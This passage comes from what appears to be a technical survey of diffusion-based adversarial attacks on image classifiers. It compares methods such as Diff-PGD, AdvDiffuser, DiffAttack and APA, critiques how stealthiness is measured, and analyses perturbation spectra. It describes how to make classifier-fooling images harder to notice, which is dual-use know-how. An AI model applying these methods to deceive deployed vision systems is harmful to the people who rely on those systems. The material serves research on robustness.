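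The results support the method more than they support this explanation of it. Removing the text prompt and using the model's attention to the picture itself improved the Fréchet distance from 69.7 to 62.9. Adding the gradient projection and momentum together made the images fool more classifiers, but the main experiment did not test them separately, so the gain may come from momentum alone.

### Preference alignment: APA

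Jiang and colleagues report that even slight changes to a code can cause "severe semantic drift", and that adding a similarity term to the attack loss does not reliably prevent it. The optimiser can raise the combined score by trading similarity for attack strength. *Adversary Preferences Alignment* (APA) treats similarity and attack strength as two preferences of the attacker and optimises them one after the other. The term "preferences" comes from work on fitting image generators to human taste, but APA collects no human ratings.

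The first stage trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, on the one photograph under attack. The reward is

R = −E‖z − ẑ(xₜ)‖²

where z is the noise added to the photograph's code, xₜ is the noisy code and ẑ is the model's estimate of the noise. This is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model, except that the training set contains a single picture. Afterwards the model tends to return that picture even from a disturbed code.

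The second stage inverts the photograph into a code and changes that code to raise the classifier's loss. After every round, it projects the code back into a small region around the original. During the last denoising steps, a further gradient adjusts the predicted noise. Since the estimate of the clean picture is poor at noisy steps, APA mixes it with the real photograph's code before passing it to the classifier. For example, when ᾱₜ is 0.19, the photograph's code has a weight of 0.9.

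APA therefore bounds the norm of the change in the code instead of the pixels, but a small change in the code can produce a large one in the picture. The LoRA reduces this risk. It also makes the diffusion model a less independent check on naturalness, because the model fits one photograph much better than any other.

### Comparison with Diff-PGD

All of these methods need a classifier's weights to compute gradients. AdvDiffuser was designed to attack that same classifier, while DiffAttack, ACA, HAM and APA mainly use it as a stand-in for others that the attacker cannot inspect. The table gives results against the classifier that supplied the gradients, which is always a ResNet-50, though the weights are not the same in every case.

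| Method | Starting point | Pixel bound | Success | Fréchet distance | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD | Photograph | ε on the pre-denoising output only | 92.1% | 22.2 | SSIM 0.89 |
| AdvDiffuser | Pure noise, with or without a photograph to imitate | None overall | 99.8% | 27.2 | LPIPS 0.05, SSIM 0.97 |
| ScoreAdv | Pure noise, with or without a photograph to imitate | None | 97.6% | 44.9 | LPIPS 0.124, SSIM 0.83 |
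| DiffAttack | Code from a photograph | None | 96.3% | 62.6 | LPIPS 0.137 |
| ACA | Code from a photograph | None | 81.4% | 71.2 | LPIPS 0.725 |
| HAM | Code from a photograph | None | 95.2% | 61.9 | LPIPS 0.197 |
| APA | Code from a photograph | None (bound on the code) | 99.6–99.7% | – | – |

SSIM stands for structural similarity. The Diff-PGD figures are from Li and colleagues' test of the default settings, and the ACA figures are from Wang and colleagues. The other figures come from each method's own developers. AdvDiffuser's ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, which makes it harder to fool. The entries for AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack are 100% minus the classifier's remaining accuracy, so they also count pictures that the classifier would have mislabelled without an attack (7.3% of the photographs for DiffAttack's ResNet-50).

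The reported Fréchet distances cannot be used to rank the methods. DiffAttack's 62.6 is the distance between 1,000 attacked images and the ImageNet validation set, and the same photographs score 57.8 before any attack. Measured the same way, AdvDiffuser's 27.2 would be a much better score than real photographs get, so AdvDiffuser must have compared its images with a different set or calculated the distance differently.

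Different teams also get different results for the same method. DiffAttack's LPIPS for ResNet-50 is 0.137 in its own paper and 0.237 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Huang and Tang give it an LPIPS of 0.169 and a success rate of 87.0%. They also measured AdvDiffuser's structural similarity as 0.83, while its developers report 0.97 to 0.99. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements the papers report. Teams usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

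Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Wang and colleagues found that HAM's images were closer to the originals than DiffAttack's (LPIPS of 0.197 against 0.237), while their success rates on ResNet-50 were nearly equal (95.2% and 96.4%). HAM took 21.6 seconds per image, DiffAttack 29.9 and ACA over 200. None of the main comparisons in the AdvDiffuser, DiffAttack, ScoreAdv and HAM papers includes Diff-PGD, so they don't show whether the extra freedom has any advantage over a shallow SDEdit pass.

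A table of CIFAR-10 results labelled "attack success rates" lists AdvDiffuser at 0.27% against an ordinary network and at 9.8% to 11.8% against three robust ones. These figures make sense only as the networks' accuracy after the attack. On that reading, the attack fails on about one image in ten for the robust networks, somewhat short of the near-100% success that Chen and colleagues claim in their summary.

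### When the object itself changes

The success rates above include every image for which the classifier's answer differs from the original label. Some of those answers may be correct, because the attack, like a deep SDEdit edit, can change the object itself. If 96 of 100 attacked images count as successes, but people would agree with the classifier's new answer on 20 of them, the attack has 76 real successes.

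A pixel budget of 16/255 makes an attack unlikely to change the object itself in most photographs. Methods that can redraw the object have no comparable safeguard, and following the classifier's gradient can lead them to change it. The gradient reflects what objects look like as well as the classifier's mistakes, so changing the object is one way to lower the score for the correct label.

Attacks that change an image's correct label have probably distorted some results already. Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with Natural Color Fool (NCF), an attack that recolours photographs, on pictures of birds and cars. When the images were made using one classifier, SENet154, other classifiers still correctly labelled 15.5% of NCF's birds and 52.6% of DiffAttack's. On cars, NCF was slightly less effective than DiffAttack, with 40.1% of its images labelled correctly against 34.9%. Chen and colleagues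 attribute NCF's success on birds to species that differ in colour, such as the clay-coloured sparrow. Recolouring such a bird can change its correct label, while a repainted car is still the same model. They did not ask bird experts to relabel the images, but their explanation fits the difference between the bird and car results well.

ACA may also change what its images show. If a picture shows something new, every good classifier should change its answer, and the attack will seem to transfer unusually well. ACA's images for Inception-v3 fooled that network 80.0% of the time and nine other classifiers 57.1% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% and 23.8% to 45.1% for DiffAttack. ACA also altered its images much more, with an LPIPS of 0.713 compared with DiffAttack's 0.219. Heavy distortion could confuse many classifiers without changing the correct label, so these results do not prove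 that ACA's objects changed. Wang and colleagues say that ACA makes "fundamental image alterations", but they are judging a rival method from example pictures.

DiffAttack's layout penalty is one response to the objection, and the ablation table shows that it has some effect. However, it constrains a picture's layout and largely ignores colour and texture, so it might not prevent a sparrow from being recoloured. The controls also weaken the attack. In DiffAttack's tests, removing them from an attack on VGG-19, another convolutional network, lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers from 38.2% to 25.5%, but nearly doubled LPIPS, from 0.150 to 0.279. Some of the extra success may come from objects that no longer match their labels.

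Saliency masks give more direct protection, since they put the original pixels back. But AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv make the mask with the classifier under attack, so it marks what that classifier uses, which may not be what a person would use. If the classifier recognises a boat mainly by the water around it, the mask preserves the water and leaves the boat free to change. Huang and Tang compared three kinds of mask, and theirs gave the best Fréchet distance, 44.9, against 54.6 and 56.8. Their test measured image quality, but it didn't include a version without a mask or check the labels.

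Labels are least reliable for images generated from scratch. The only label available is the one the attacker gave the diffusion model, and the model's output does not always match it. In the face experiment, an attack succeeds when the diffusion model is asked to generate a female face and the classifier classifies the result as male. The face belongs to no real person, so the label cannot be checked against facts about that person.

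In the AdvDiffuser paper, Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on their adversarial images. Accuracy on clean test images was 81.8% after training on images based on photographs and 61.2% after training on images made from scratch, compared with 94.7% for ordinary training. Wrong labels in the from-scratch images could explain their lower accuracy, but so could unrealistic images or an attack that is harder to learn from. The experiment does not distinguish among these explanations.

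The most direct way to address this is to show people the attacked images without the originals and ask what they contain. An image would count as a success only if people still chose the original label and the classifier did not. The success tables for AdvDiffuser, ScoreAdv, DiffAttack and HAM do not use this criterion. Asking whether an image looks natural would not be enough, because a terrier changed into a realistic spaniel would still look natural. Each image would also need several judges, because many ImageNet labels are for breeds that most people cannot tell apart.

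## What perturbation maps show about high-frequency noise

Researchers use perturbation maps to see what an attack did to a picture, which success rates and similarity scores do not show. A map displays the difference between the adversarial image and the original at every pixel. These maps are the usual evidence for the claim that PGD adds high-frequency noise while diffusion-guided attacks make smoother changes. High-frequency noise varies sharply from one pixel to the next, like film grain, whereas a low-frequency pattern such as a soft shadow varies gradually.

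### Making a map

A difference of a few brightness levels is nearly invisible, so researchers magnify it. Xue and colleagues subtract the adversarial image from the original and multiply by five, which turns a change of 16 levels into one of 80. Pixels that the attack brightened then have negative values, which a screen cannot display directly. One solution is to display zero as mid-grey (level 128), so that +16 and −16 appear as 208 and 48. If the software instead displays every negative value as black, about half of the noise disappears. Xue and colleagues do not explain how their maps display negative values.

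Magnification can also hide the largest changes. If zero is mid-grey and changes are multiplied by five, the map can't distinguish between changes larger than about 25 levels. PGD noise with a budget of 16/255 stays within that range, but changes in the denoised output of Diff-PGD, x₀ⁿ, may not. Li and colleagues measured a largest change of 63 levels at the default settings, which would look the same on this map as a change of 26.

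Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used another kind of map. At each pixel, they took the length of the combined red, green and blue changes:

m = √( δ_red² + δ_green² + δ_blue² )

Plotting only the magnitude m of the change at each pixel removes the sign and some of the grain. If an attack moves every colour value up or down by exactly 16 levels, m is about 28 at every pixel, and the map is one flat tone however grainy the noise is. Each map is also scaled separately, so the maps show where each attack changed the image but not which attack changed it more. If a map is divided by its largest value, a change of 4 levels appears at 25% of full brightness when the largest change is 16, and at 6% when it is 63.

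Histogram equalisation is a stronger kind of rescaling that reassigns brightness so that every shade is about equally common. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) used it to display frequencies. The resulting pictures show which frequencies have higher values but not by how much, so a bright area may be a thousand times stronger than a dark one or only slightly stronger.

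The printed size of a perturbation map also affects how much noise is visible. Software that shrinks a figure averages neighbouring pixels, so a change of +16 next to one of −16 becomes zero. The finest noise therefore disappears first, which is a good reason to follow Xue and colleagues' advice to zoom in on a computer screen.

### The maps in the Diff-PGD paper

Xue and colleagues describe PGD's map as containing more high-frequency noise, which is only weakly related to the image's local patterns, and the map of x₀ⁿ as smoother and highly dependent on local structure. They show more examples at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255.

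This is a judgement by eye, since Xue and colleagues did not measure the spectrum of either perturbation or how closely either one follows the picture. The comparison is also uneven, because x₀ⁿ has just been through a denoiser and the PGD image has not. The main figures include no map of the pre-denoising output, xⁿ, but the researchers call it noisier than x₀ⁿ. At least some of the smoothness of x₀ⁿ therefore seems to come from the last run of SDEdit.

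### From maps to spectra

A spectrum replaces the visual judgement with numbers. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves that run across the picture in different directions. For one colour channel of a map that is N pixels wide and N pixels high, it is

F(u, v) = (1/N) · Σ δ(a, b) · exp( −2πi · (ua + vb) / N )

The sum runs over all pixels (a, b), and u and v count how many waves fit across the width and the height. The wave's amplitude is |F(u, v)|, and its power is |F(u, v)|². With the factor 1/N, the powers add up to the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm. The spectrum therefore shows how much of that squared norm each frequency contributes.

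The zero frequency, u = v = 0, represents the average change. The highest frequency in each direction is N/2 waves across the image, or 112 for an image 224 pixels on each side. At that frequency, the value alternates from one pixel to the next.

Researchers turn this two-dimensional table into a curve by grouping the frequencies into rings according to their distance from zero, √(u² + v²). Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo add up the power in each ring and divide by the total, leaving out the zero frequency, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023). Shaar and colleagues average the power in each ring instead.

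Averaging the power over each ring of the spectrum and summing it are both correct, but they can produce very different curves. A ring at distance k from the center contains about 2πk frequencies, so the ring at 100 contains ten times as many as the ring at 10. White noise has the same power at every frequency, so its averaged curve is flat while its summed curve rises steeply.

White noise also looks fine-grained because most frequencies are high. In a 224-pixel picture, only about 5% of frequencies are below 28 waves across the picture, a quarter of the maximum. The power in photographs falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so white noise, which has a flat spectrum, has a far larger share of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does.

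### Equal norms at opposite ends of the spectrum

Suppose one perturbation raises every value in an image by ε, and another raises and lowers alternate pixels by ε in a checkerboard pattern. Both change every value by the same magnitude, so they have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

The uniform shift and the checkerboard have the same total power, N²ε² per channel, but at different frequencies. The shift has all its power at zero frequency and makes the picture slightly brighter. The checkerboard has all its power at u = v = N/2, the highest frequency, and adds the finest possible grain. Averaging over two-by-two pixel blocks would erase the checkerboard but leave the shift unchanged.

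A norm budget therefore doesn't limit the frequency of the noise. A map of absolute changes wouldn't distinguish the two perturbations either, and a spectrum that leaves out the zero frequency wouldn't show the uniform shift at all.

### The effect of the sign step

Suppose a dog covers 10% of a picture, and the gradient is 100 times as strong on the dog as in the background. The background then contributes about 0.09% of the gradient's power. Once PGD takes the signs, every pixel moves by the same amount, and the background contributes 90% of the perturbation's power. This helps explain why PGD's map is only weakly related to the picture.

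The sign step also adds higher frequencies. If the gradient varies across the picture as a single sine wave, its sign is a square wave, which jumps between +1 and −1. A square wave consists of a sine wave at the original frequency plus weaker ones at odd multiples of it (three times, five times and so on). These extra waves have 19% of the total power. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign step in their own attack likewise moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. Their ℓ2 version rescales the gradient without taking signs, so it adds no new frequencies.

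### Why denoising smooths

A simple model of a denoiser multiplies each frequency of a noisy image by a fixed number g. Let S be the average power of clean images at that frequency, and let σ² be the power of the noise, which is the same at every frequency. The expected squared error is

(1 − g)² · S + g² · σ²

The first term comes from the part of the picture that the denoiser removes, and the second from the noise that it lets through. The error is smallest when

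g = S / (S + σ²)

This is the earlier formula for Gaussian data, with frequencies as the directions. If σ² = 1, the denoiser passes 99% of the amplitude at a frequency where S = 100, and 9% where S = 0.1. When the power S falls as 1/f², these two frequencies differ by a factor of about 32, as with 3 waves and 95 waves across the same picture.

The same filter acts on both the image and the perturbation. If the perturbation starts with a flat spectrum, the filter leaves its low frequencies almost unchanged and removes nearly all of its high frequencies.

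Maps made with different edit depths are not directly comparable, because a deeper edit smooths more. The denoiser passes half the amplitude at the frequency where S = σ². If power falls as 1/f², that frequency is inversely proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise. σ is about 26 brightness levels in Xue and colleagues' main attack and about 92 in their deepest edits, so in this model the half-amplitude frequency in the deepest edits is 28% of that in the main attack.

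Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, use a closely related ratio of picture to noise:

SNRₜ(u, v) = √ᾱₜ · |x₀(u, v)| / ( √(1 − ᾱₜ) · |z(u, v)| )

Here x₀(u, v) and z(u, v) are the Fourier transforms of the clean picture and the added noise. The ratio falls at every frequency as diffusion proceeds. Since photographs have little amplitude at high frequencies, the noise hides their fine detail first, but it eventually damages the broad shapes too.

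A trained denoiser, unlike this fixed filter, can keep fine changes in fur while removing them from sky. The remaining changes should then follow the local structure of the picture, which is how Xue and colleagues describe the map of x₀ⁿ.

### Is adversarial noise high-frequency?

Many researchers have assumed that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, so some have proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They ran PGD on every test image, kept the cases where the network was wrong, and averaged the perturbations' amplitude at each frequency.

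Against an ordinarily trained network, PGD produced noise with amplitudes spread evenly across the spectrum. This noise was high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the same attack produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, with a spectrum similar to that of natural images. PGD can therefore make smooth perturbations without a diffusion model if the classifier is robust.

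Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to noise at lower frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added single waves of a fixed strength to images, the ordinary network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker can therefore use the frequencies that JPEG compression preserves.

The high frequencies also contain information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images stripped of nearly everything except fine detail. The networks still reached more than 50% accuracy, using features that people can hardly see. A grainy gradient may therefore reflect a pattern useful for classification, even if it looks like random noise.

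Maiya and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to analyse how strongly each frequency of a perturbation affects a network's output, and found that the pattern depends on the data set. In ordinarily trained networks, high frequencies mattered most for CIFAR-10, while low and middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and TinyImageNet. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 pattern towards low frequencies, but on the other two data sets it only concentrated the existing pattern.

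A second experiment suggests why. The researchers trained networks on images with a random 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies deleted. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could evidently rely on finer detail instead, while the ImageNet network depended much more on broad shapes and shading.

Maiya and colleagues analysed gradients and treated their spectrum as proportional to that of the perturbation. PGD's sign step breaks this proportionality, so actual PGD noise on ImageNet probably contains more high-frequency power than the gradients do.

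Image size could also explain the difference between data sets. Twelve waves across an object that fills the picture are close to the maximum of 16 for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but far below the maximum of 112 for a 224-pixel image. However, Maiya and colleagues shrank the images from the two larger data sets, trained new networks on them, and report similar behaviour at the different sizes.

Krishnamachari and colleagues provide further evidence against this explanation. They measured the spectrum of the loss gradient for 1,000 images per data set. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, but networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low ones. Both sets contain 32-pixel images, so image size cannot explain the difference.

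Frequency sensitivity also varies with the classifier's design and training. On ImageNet, most ordinary networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones. Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer to middle and high ones. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every data set.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely resembled the frequency sensitivity of the network under attack. To test whether sensitivity shapes the perturbations, they trained networks with an extra penalty on sensitivity outside a chosen frequency band. PGD perturbations against a network sensitive mainly to middle frequencies had most of their power at those frequencies. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across existing networks, because the researchers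 changed the sensitivity themselves.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found an even spectrum, while Krishnamachari and colleagues found a high-frequency one. Much of this apparent disagreement may come from how they plot the results. Yin and colleagues show each frequency separately, while Krishnamachari and colleagues add up the power in each ring. An even spectrum would rise with frequency in the second kind of plot because the outer rings contain more frequencies. For the same reason, a curve for ImageNet that peaks in the middle means that the average power per frequency is already falling beyond that point, which agrees with the low-to-middle result of Maiya and colleagues.

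The study by Pei and colleagues seems at first to support the older view. They split images into amplitude and phase (the position of each wave) and measured how much adversarial perturbations changed each, using several networks, attacks and perturbation budgets. The damage to both rose roughly steadily with frequency.

But even noise with a flat spectrum would have a similar effect. Noise with an amplitude of 0.3 can shift the phase of a wave in the picture by at most about 2 degrees if the wave has an amplitude of 10, but by up to 180 degrees if the wave has an amplitude of only 0.1. The phase damage therefore depends on how strong the noise is relative to the picture. The change in amplitude also depends partly on this ratio. It averages about 64% of the noise's amplitude where the picture is much stronger than the noise, and close to 100% where the picture is much weaker. So the rising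 curves do not show that the perturbations contain more power at high frequencies.

| Study | What it measured | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Amplitudes of PGD perturbations | CIFAR-10: even | CIFAR-10: low |
| Maiya and colleagues | Gradients under PGD attack | CIFAR-10: high; ImageNet and TinyImageNet: low to middle | Lower or more concentrated |
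| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Gradients, power added up in rings | CIFAR-10: high; ImageNet: wide range, peak in the middle; SVHN: low | Low on all three |
| Pei and colleagues | Damage to the amplitude and phase of images | Rises with frequency (several networks) | – |

Xue and colleagues mainly attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. According to Krishnamachari and colleagues, such a network is sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, so its gradients contain more than fine grain. The grain in the PGD maps probably comes from both those gradients and the sign step, and it stands out because the photographs have so little power at high frequencies. "High-frequency noise" fairly describes how the maps look beside the photographs, but it is not a general property of adversarial examples.

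### The spectra in Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurements of a smooth attack. Their method, Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but runs no diffusion steps. The encoder compresses a 256×256-pixel picture from 196,608 values to a code of 4,096, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. LTA adjusts the code over 150 rounds to raise the classifier's loss.

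In each round, the classifier receives four randomly resized and cropped copies of the rebuilt picture. A penalty discourages but does not forbid changes of more than 16 levels. Every tenth round, the attacker also blurs the accumulated change in the code with a small Gaussian filter.

Shaar and colleagues computed the average spectrum of LTA's perturbations for 100 images and compared it with the spectra of seven other attacks. The power in LTA's spectrum was more concentrated near zero frequency than that of any other method, and it fell more steeply as frequency rose. The perturbation maps agreed with the spectra. LTA's changes were concentrated on the main object, while those of the pixel-based attacks were spread out like a texture. The comparison includes DiffAttack and several relatives of PGD designed to fool unseen classifiers, but not PGD itself.

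This smoothness comes from the autoencoder's decoder and the blurring. Each position in the code corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the attacker cannot directly control single pixels. The blur acts on three by three positions, or about 24 by 24 pixels. The paper compares the success and image quality of versions with and without the blur, but not their spectra, so it is unknown how much of the smoothness comes from the decoder alone. The results do not show that a diffusion denoiser would have the same effect.

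A smooth perturbation can still be large. The reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of average squared error, implies that LTA typically changes a pixel value by about 20 levels when it attacks ResNet-50. This exceeds the nominal maximum of 16, which is possible because the penalty is soft. P2FA, one of the pixel-based attacks, typically changes a value by about 11 levels, so LTA's perturbations have almost three times the total power. If a tenth of LTA's power and three tenths of P2FA's were at high frequencies, both would add nearly the same amount of fine noise. The steepness of a spectrum describes only the mix of frequencies, so estimating the amount of fine noise also requires the total power.

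Shaar and colleagues also passed unattacked pictures through the autoencoder. This alone changed pixel values by about 13 levels on average, which corresponds to about 42% of the squared change in the attacked pictures. A map that compares an LTA image with the original photograph therefore includes the autoencoder's errors as well as the attack. These errors probably make LTA look less smooth than it is, because autoencoders tend to lose fine texture.

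### The missing control for SDEdit

Diff-PGD has the same problem, because the map of x₀ⁿ combines the changes made by the attack with those SDEdit makes when it reconstructs the photograph. Xue and colleagues do not report how SDEdit changes the unattacked photographs, so readers cannot tell from the maps how much of the smoothness comes from the attack.

The simple denoiser model suggests that the reconstruction part could be large. In the table, σ² = 1 represents the noise in the main experiments, which is about 26 levels. On that scale, a perturbation of 16 levels with a flat spectrum has a power of 0.38 at every frequency.

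| | Low frequency (S = 100) | High frequency (S = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of amplitude that the denoiser passes | 99% | 9% |
| Power of the reconstruction error | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Power of the surviving perturbation | 0.37 | 0.003 |

Even without an attack, the reconstruction error has eleven times as much power at the low frequency as at the high one, so a map of a clean photograph after SDEdit could look smooth. It could also follow the structure of the picture, since the denoiser's errors depend on the picture's content. Xue and colleagues point out these same two features in the map of x₀ⁿ.

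In this model, the attack accounts for only 27% of the map's power at the low frequency and 3% at the high one. The real shares are probably higher, because the model assumes a flat spectrum while Diff-PGD optimizes for perturbations that survive denoising, but finding out how much higher would require measuring them.

The measurement uses the earlier split of x₀ⁿ − x into two parts. Let c be the result of running SDEdit on the original photograph x with the same noise as for x₀ⁿ. A map of c − x then shows the effect of the reconstruction, and a map of x₀ⁿ − c shows the effect of the attack.

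In the example above, using independent noise for the two runs would add a power of about 1.96 to the second map at the low frequency, roughly five times the attack's power there. Repeating the procedure with several noise draws would show which features are stable. With K = 3, each extra draw requires three passes through the denoiser and no gradients.

The same control would help with another set of maps in the Diff-PGD paper. Xue and colleagues passed finished adversarial images through a diffusion purifier and mapped what it changed. The changes were mostly noise for PGD images and "more meaningful features" for Diff-PGD images, where they were also smaller in ℓ2 norm. But a purifier also changes clean photographs, so some of those features may be ordinary picture detail that it would have altered anyway.

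One further map would separate the effect of the final denoising from that of the guidance during the attack. This map would subtract c from a finished PGD image that has been run through SDEdit, again with the same noise. If it were as smooth as x₀ⁿ − c, the smoothness would come from the last pass through the denoiser. A grainier or much fainter map would mean that the gradient through the denoiser had a separate effect.

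## How stealthiness is measured, by formula and by human judgement

A perturbation map shows where an attack changed a picture, but not whether anyone would notice. Researchers usually support a claim of stealthiness with an image-quality formula, and sometimes with a survey. The two often disagree, partly because "stealthy" has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

The first meaning of stealthiness is that a viewer cannot tell the adversarial image from its original when the two are side by side. This test is hard for an attacker to pass because any visible difference counts, even a harmless one such as changing a red car to blue.

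The second is that the image looks unaltered on its own. Without the original, the viewer has to judge it by what photographs generally look like. The blue car may now pass, but faint grain across a clear sky may still fail.

In the third sense, an attacked image is stealthy if an automatic detector does not flag it. The detector may be a statistical test, such as the PixelCNN likelihood test of Song and colleagues, or a neural network. Its quality depends on the share of attacked images it flags and the share of ordinary images it flags by mistake.

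An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people can't see a checkerboard pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels by one brightness level, but a program that measures the highest spatial frequency could easily detect it. Xue and colleagues define stealthiness as whether human observers can detect the perturbation, but this definition doesn't specify whether the observers also see the original image.

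### Four common formulas

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the average squared change on a logarithmic scale. If MSE is the mean squared difference between two images whose values run from 0 to 255, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means the images are closer. Halving every change adds about 6 dB. The formula doesn't account for where the changes are or what pattern they form.

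The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y window by window. In each small window, it uses the mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ of each image, and the covariance σₓᵧ between them:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ( (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) )

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on this scale, prevent division by very small numbers in dark or flat windows. The final score is the average over all windows.

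LPIPS feeds both images to an image-recognition network and compares the features inside it:

LPIPS = Σₗ average over positions of ‖ wₗ ∘ ( fₗ(x) − fₗ(y) ) ‖²

Here fₗ are the features at layer l, scaled to the same length at every position. The weights wₗ come from people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. The network inside LPIPS is usually a classifier, so an attack on a similar classifier may change the LPIPS features more than it changes what people see.

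The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images instead of two individual images. It runs every image through Inception-v3, collects 2,048 features per image, and summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Two attacks that change every image by the same amount can produce different distances. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the originals. If an attack raises it by 1 in every image, the distance is 1. If an attack raises it by 1 in a random half of the images and lowers it by 1 in the others, the mean stays at 0, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the distance is only 0.17.

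| Measure | What it compares | Better score | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | An image with its original | Higher | Side by side |
| SSIM | An image with its original | Higher | Side by side |
| LPIPS | An image with its original | Lower | Side by side |
| FID | A set of images with another set | Lower | On its own, but only for the set as a whole |

None of the four addresses automatic detection. They also give no threshold at which a person begins to notice a change.

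### Why 16/255 guarantees 24 dB

With a budget of ε = 16/255, no pixel value can move by more than 16 levels. The mean squared difference is therefore at most 16² = 256, and

PSNR ≥ 10 · log₁₀( 255² / 16² ) ≈ 24.05 dB

This holds for any pattern. The uniform shift and the checkerboard described earlier both have a PSNR of 24.05 dB if they change every value by 16 levels. A reported PSNR of 25 dB for an attack at this budget therefore mostly reflects the budget.

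SSIM does distinguish the two patterns. In a window with a mean brightness of 120, the uniform shift scores 0.99. The checkerboard's score depends on the texture underneath, and is about 0.21 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2 levels and about 0.93 in a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40 levels. This matches ordinary experience, since grain is much easier to see on a smooth surface than on a rough one.

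Published results show the PSNR floor that a hard pixel limit creates. Shaar and colleagues ran six pixel-based attacks on three classifiers, and all 18 average PSNRs were between 24.9 and 27.8 dB. Only DiffAttack and their own LTA, which have no hard pixel limit, fell below 24 dB.

For Diff-PGD, the guarantee covers the pre-denoising output xⁿ but not the denoised output x₀ⁿ. The root-mean-square changes that Li and colleagues measured against ResNet-50 correspond to a PSNR of about 30.6 dB for Diff-PGD and 33.5 dB for PGD, so PGD scores better on this measure. Diff-PGD scores better on Fréchet distance in the same test. Both results can be correct because any change to the original image lowers PSNR, while the Fréchet distance rises only when the set as a whole looks different.

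### Conditions for a fair comparison with PGD

A fair comparison uses the same images for both attacks, because noise that is visible against a clear sky may be hidden in grass. If the comparison counts only successful attacks, it should include only images on which both succeeded. Otherwise, one attack may seem stealthier because it succeeded only on easy images.

Attacks should also be compared on the same classifier and at the same success rate. An attack that fails half the time may look stealthy only because it changes the image too little. Success rates near 100% hide differences in strength, since one attack might have succeeded with a much smaller change.

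The last condition is an equal budget or, for the denoised output of Diff-PGD, an equal measured distance from the original.

It may be impossible to match two attacks on both success rate and budget. In Li and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, PGD succeeded more often than Diff-PGD, so it could have matched Diff-PGD's success rate with a smaller budget. It would then be more informative to compare the attacks twice, once at equal distance and once with each attack at the smallest budget that reaches a chosen success rate. The second comparison matters more to an attacker, who has no reason to use a budget of 16/255 if 4/255 is enough.

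Huang and Tang state that norm-bounded attacks are easier to notice than unrestricted ones, and illustrate this with example pictures. Against ResNet-50, the norm-bounded attack PGD and the unrestricted attack ScoreAdv have similar success rates, at 94.4% and 97.6%. However, PGD may have used a larger perturbation budget than it needed, so the comparison does not establish whether a weaker PGD attack would have been visible.

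In the control described earlier, Shaar and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without an attack, and the resulting images had an LPIPS of 0.118. In the same paper, DiffAttack, which also uses Stable Diffusion, had an LPIPS of 0.124 for images made with ResNet-50. Most of DiffAttack's measured change could therefore come from compressing and rebuilding the picture, though the comparison is rough because the two methods may process images at different sizes.

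### The Diff-PGD survey

Xue and colleagues used an online form to test how realistic Diff-PGD images look to people. They chose ten photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set and showed three versions of each together, in random order: clean, attacked with PGD, and attacked with Diff-PGD. Both attacks used the settings of the main experiments. Participants were told that some images contained malicious noise and could select as many versions as they found realistic.

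The 87 participants, most of whom were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, chose the Diff-PGD images as realistic more often than the PGD images. Xue and colleagues present the average rates in a bar chart, without a significance test or a breakdown by photograph.

Eighty-seven people is a reasonable number, since each judged ten photographs, giving 870 judgements of each version. The small number of photographs is a greater weakness. If the two attacks were equally realistic, Diff-PGD would still win by chance on at least eight of ten photographs about 5% of the time, and on at least nine about 1% of the time. Without results for each photograph, readers cannot tell whether the advantage was consistent or came from a few photographs with large smooth areas, where PGD's grain shows most.

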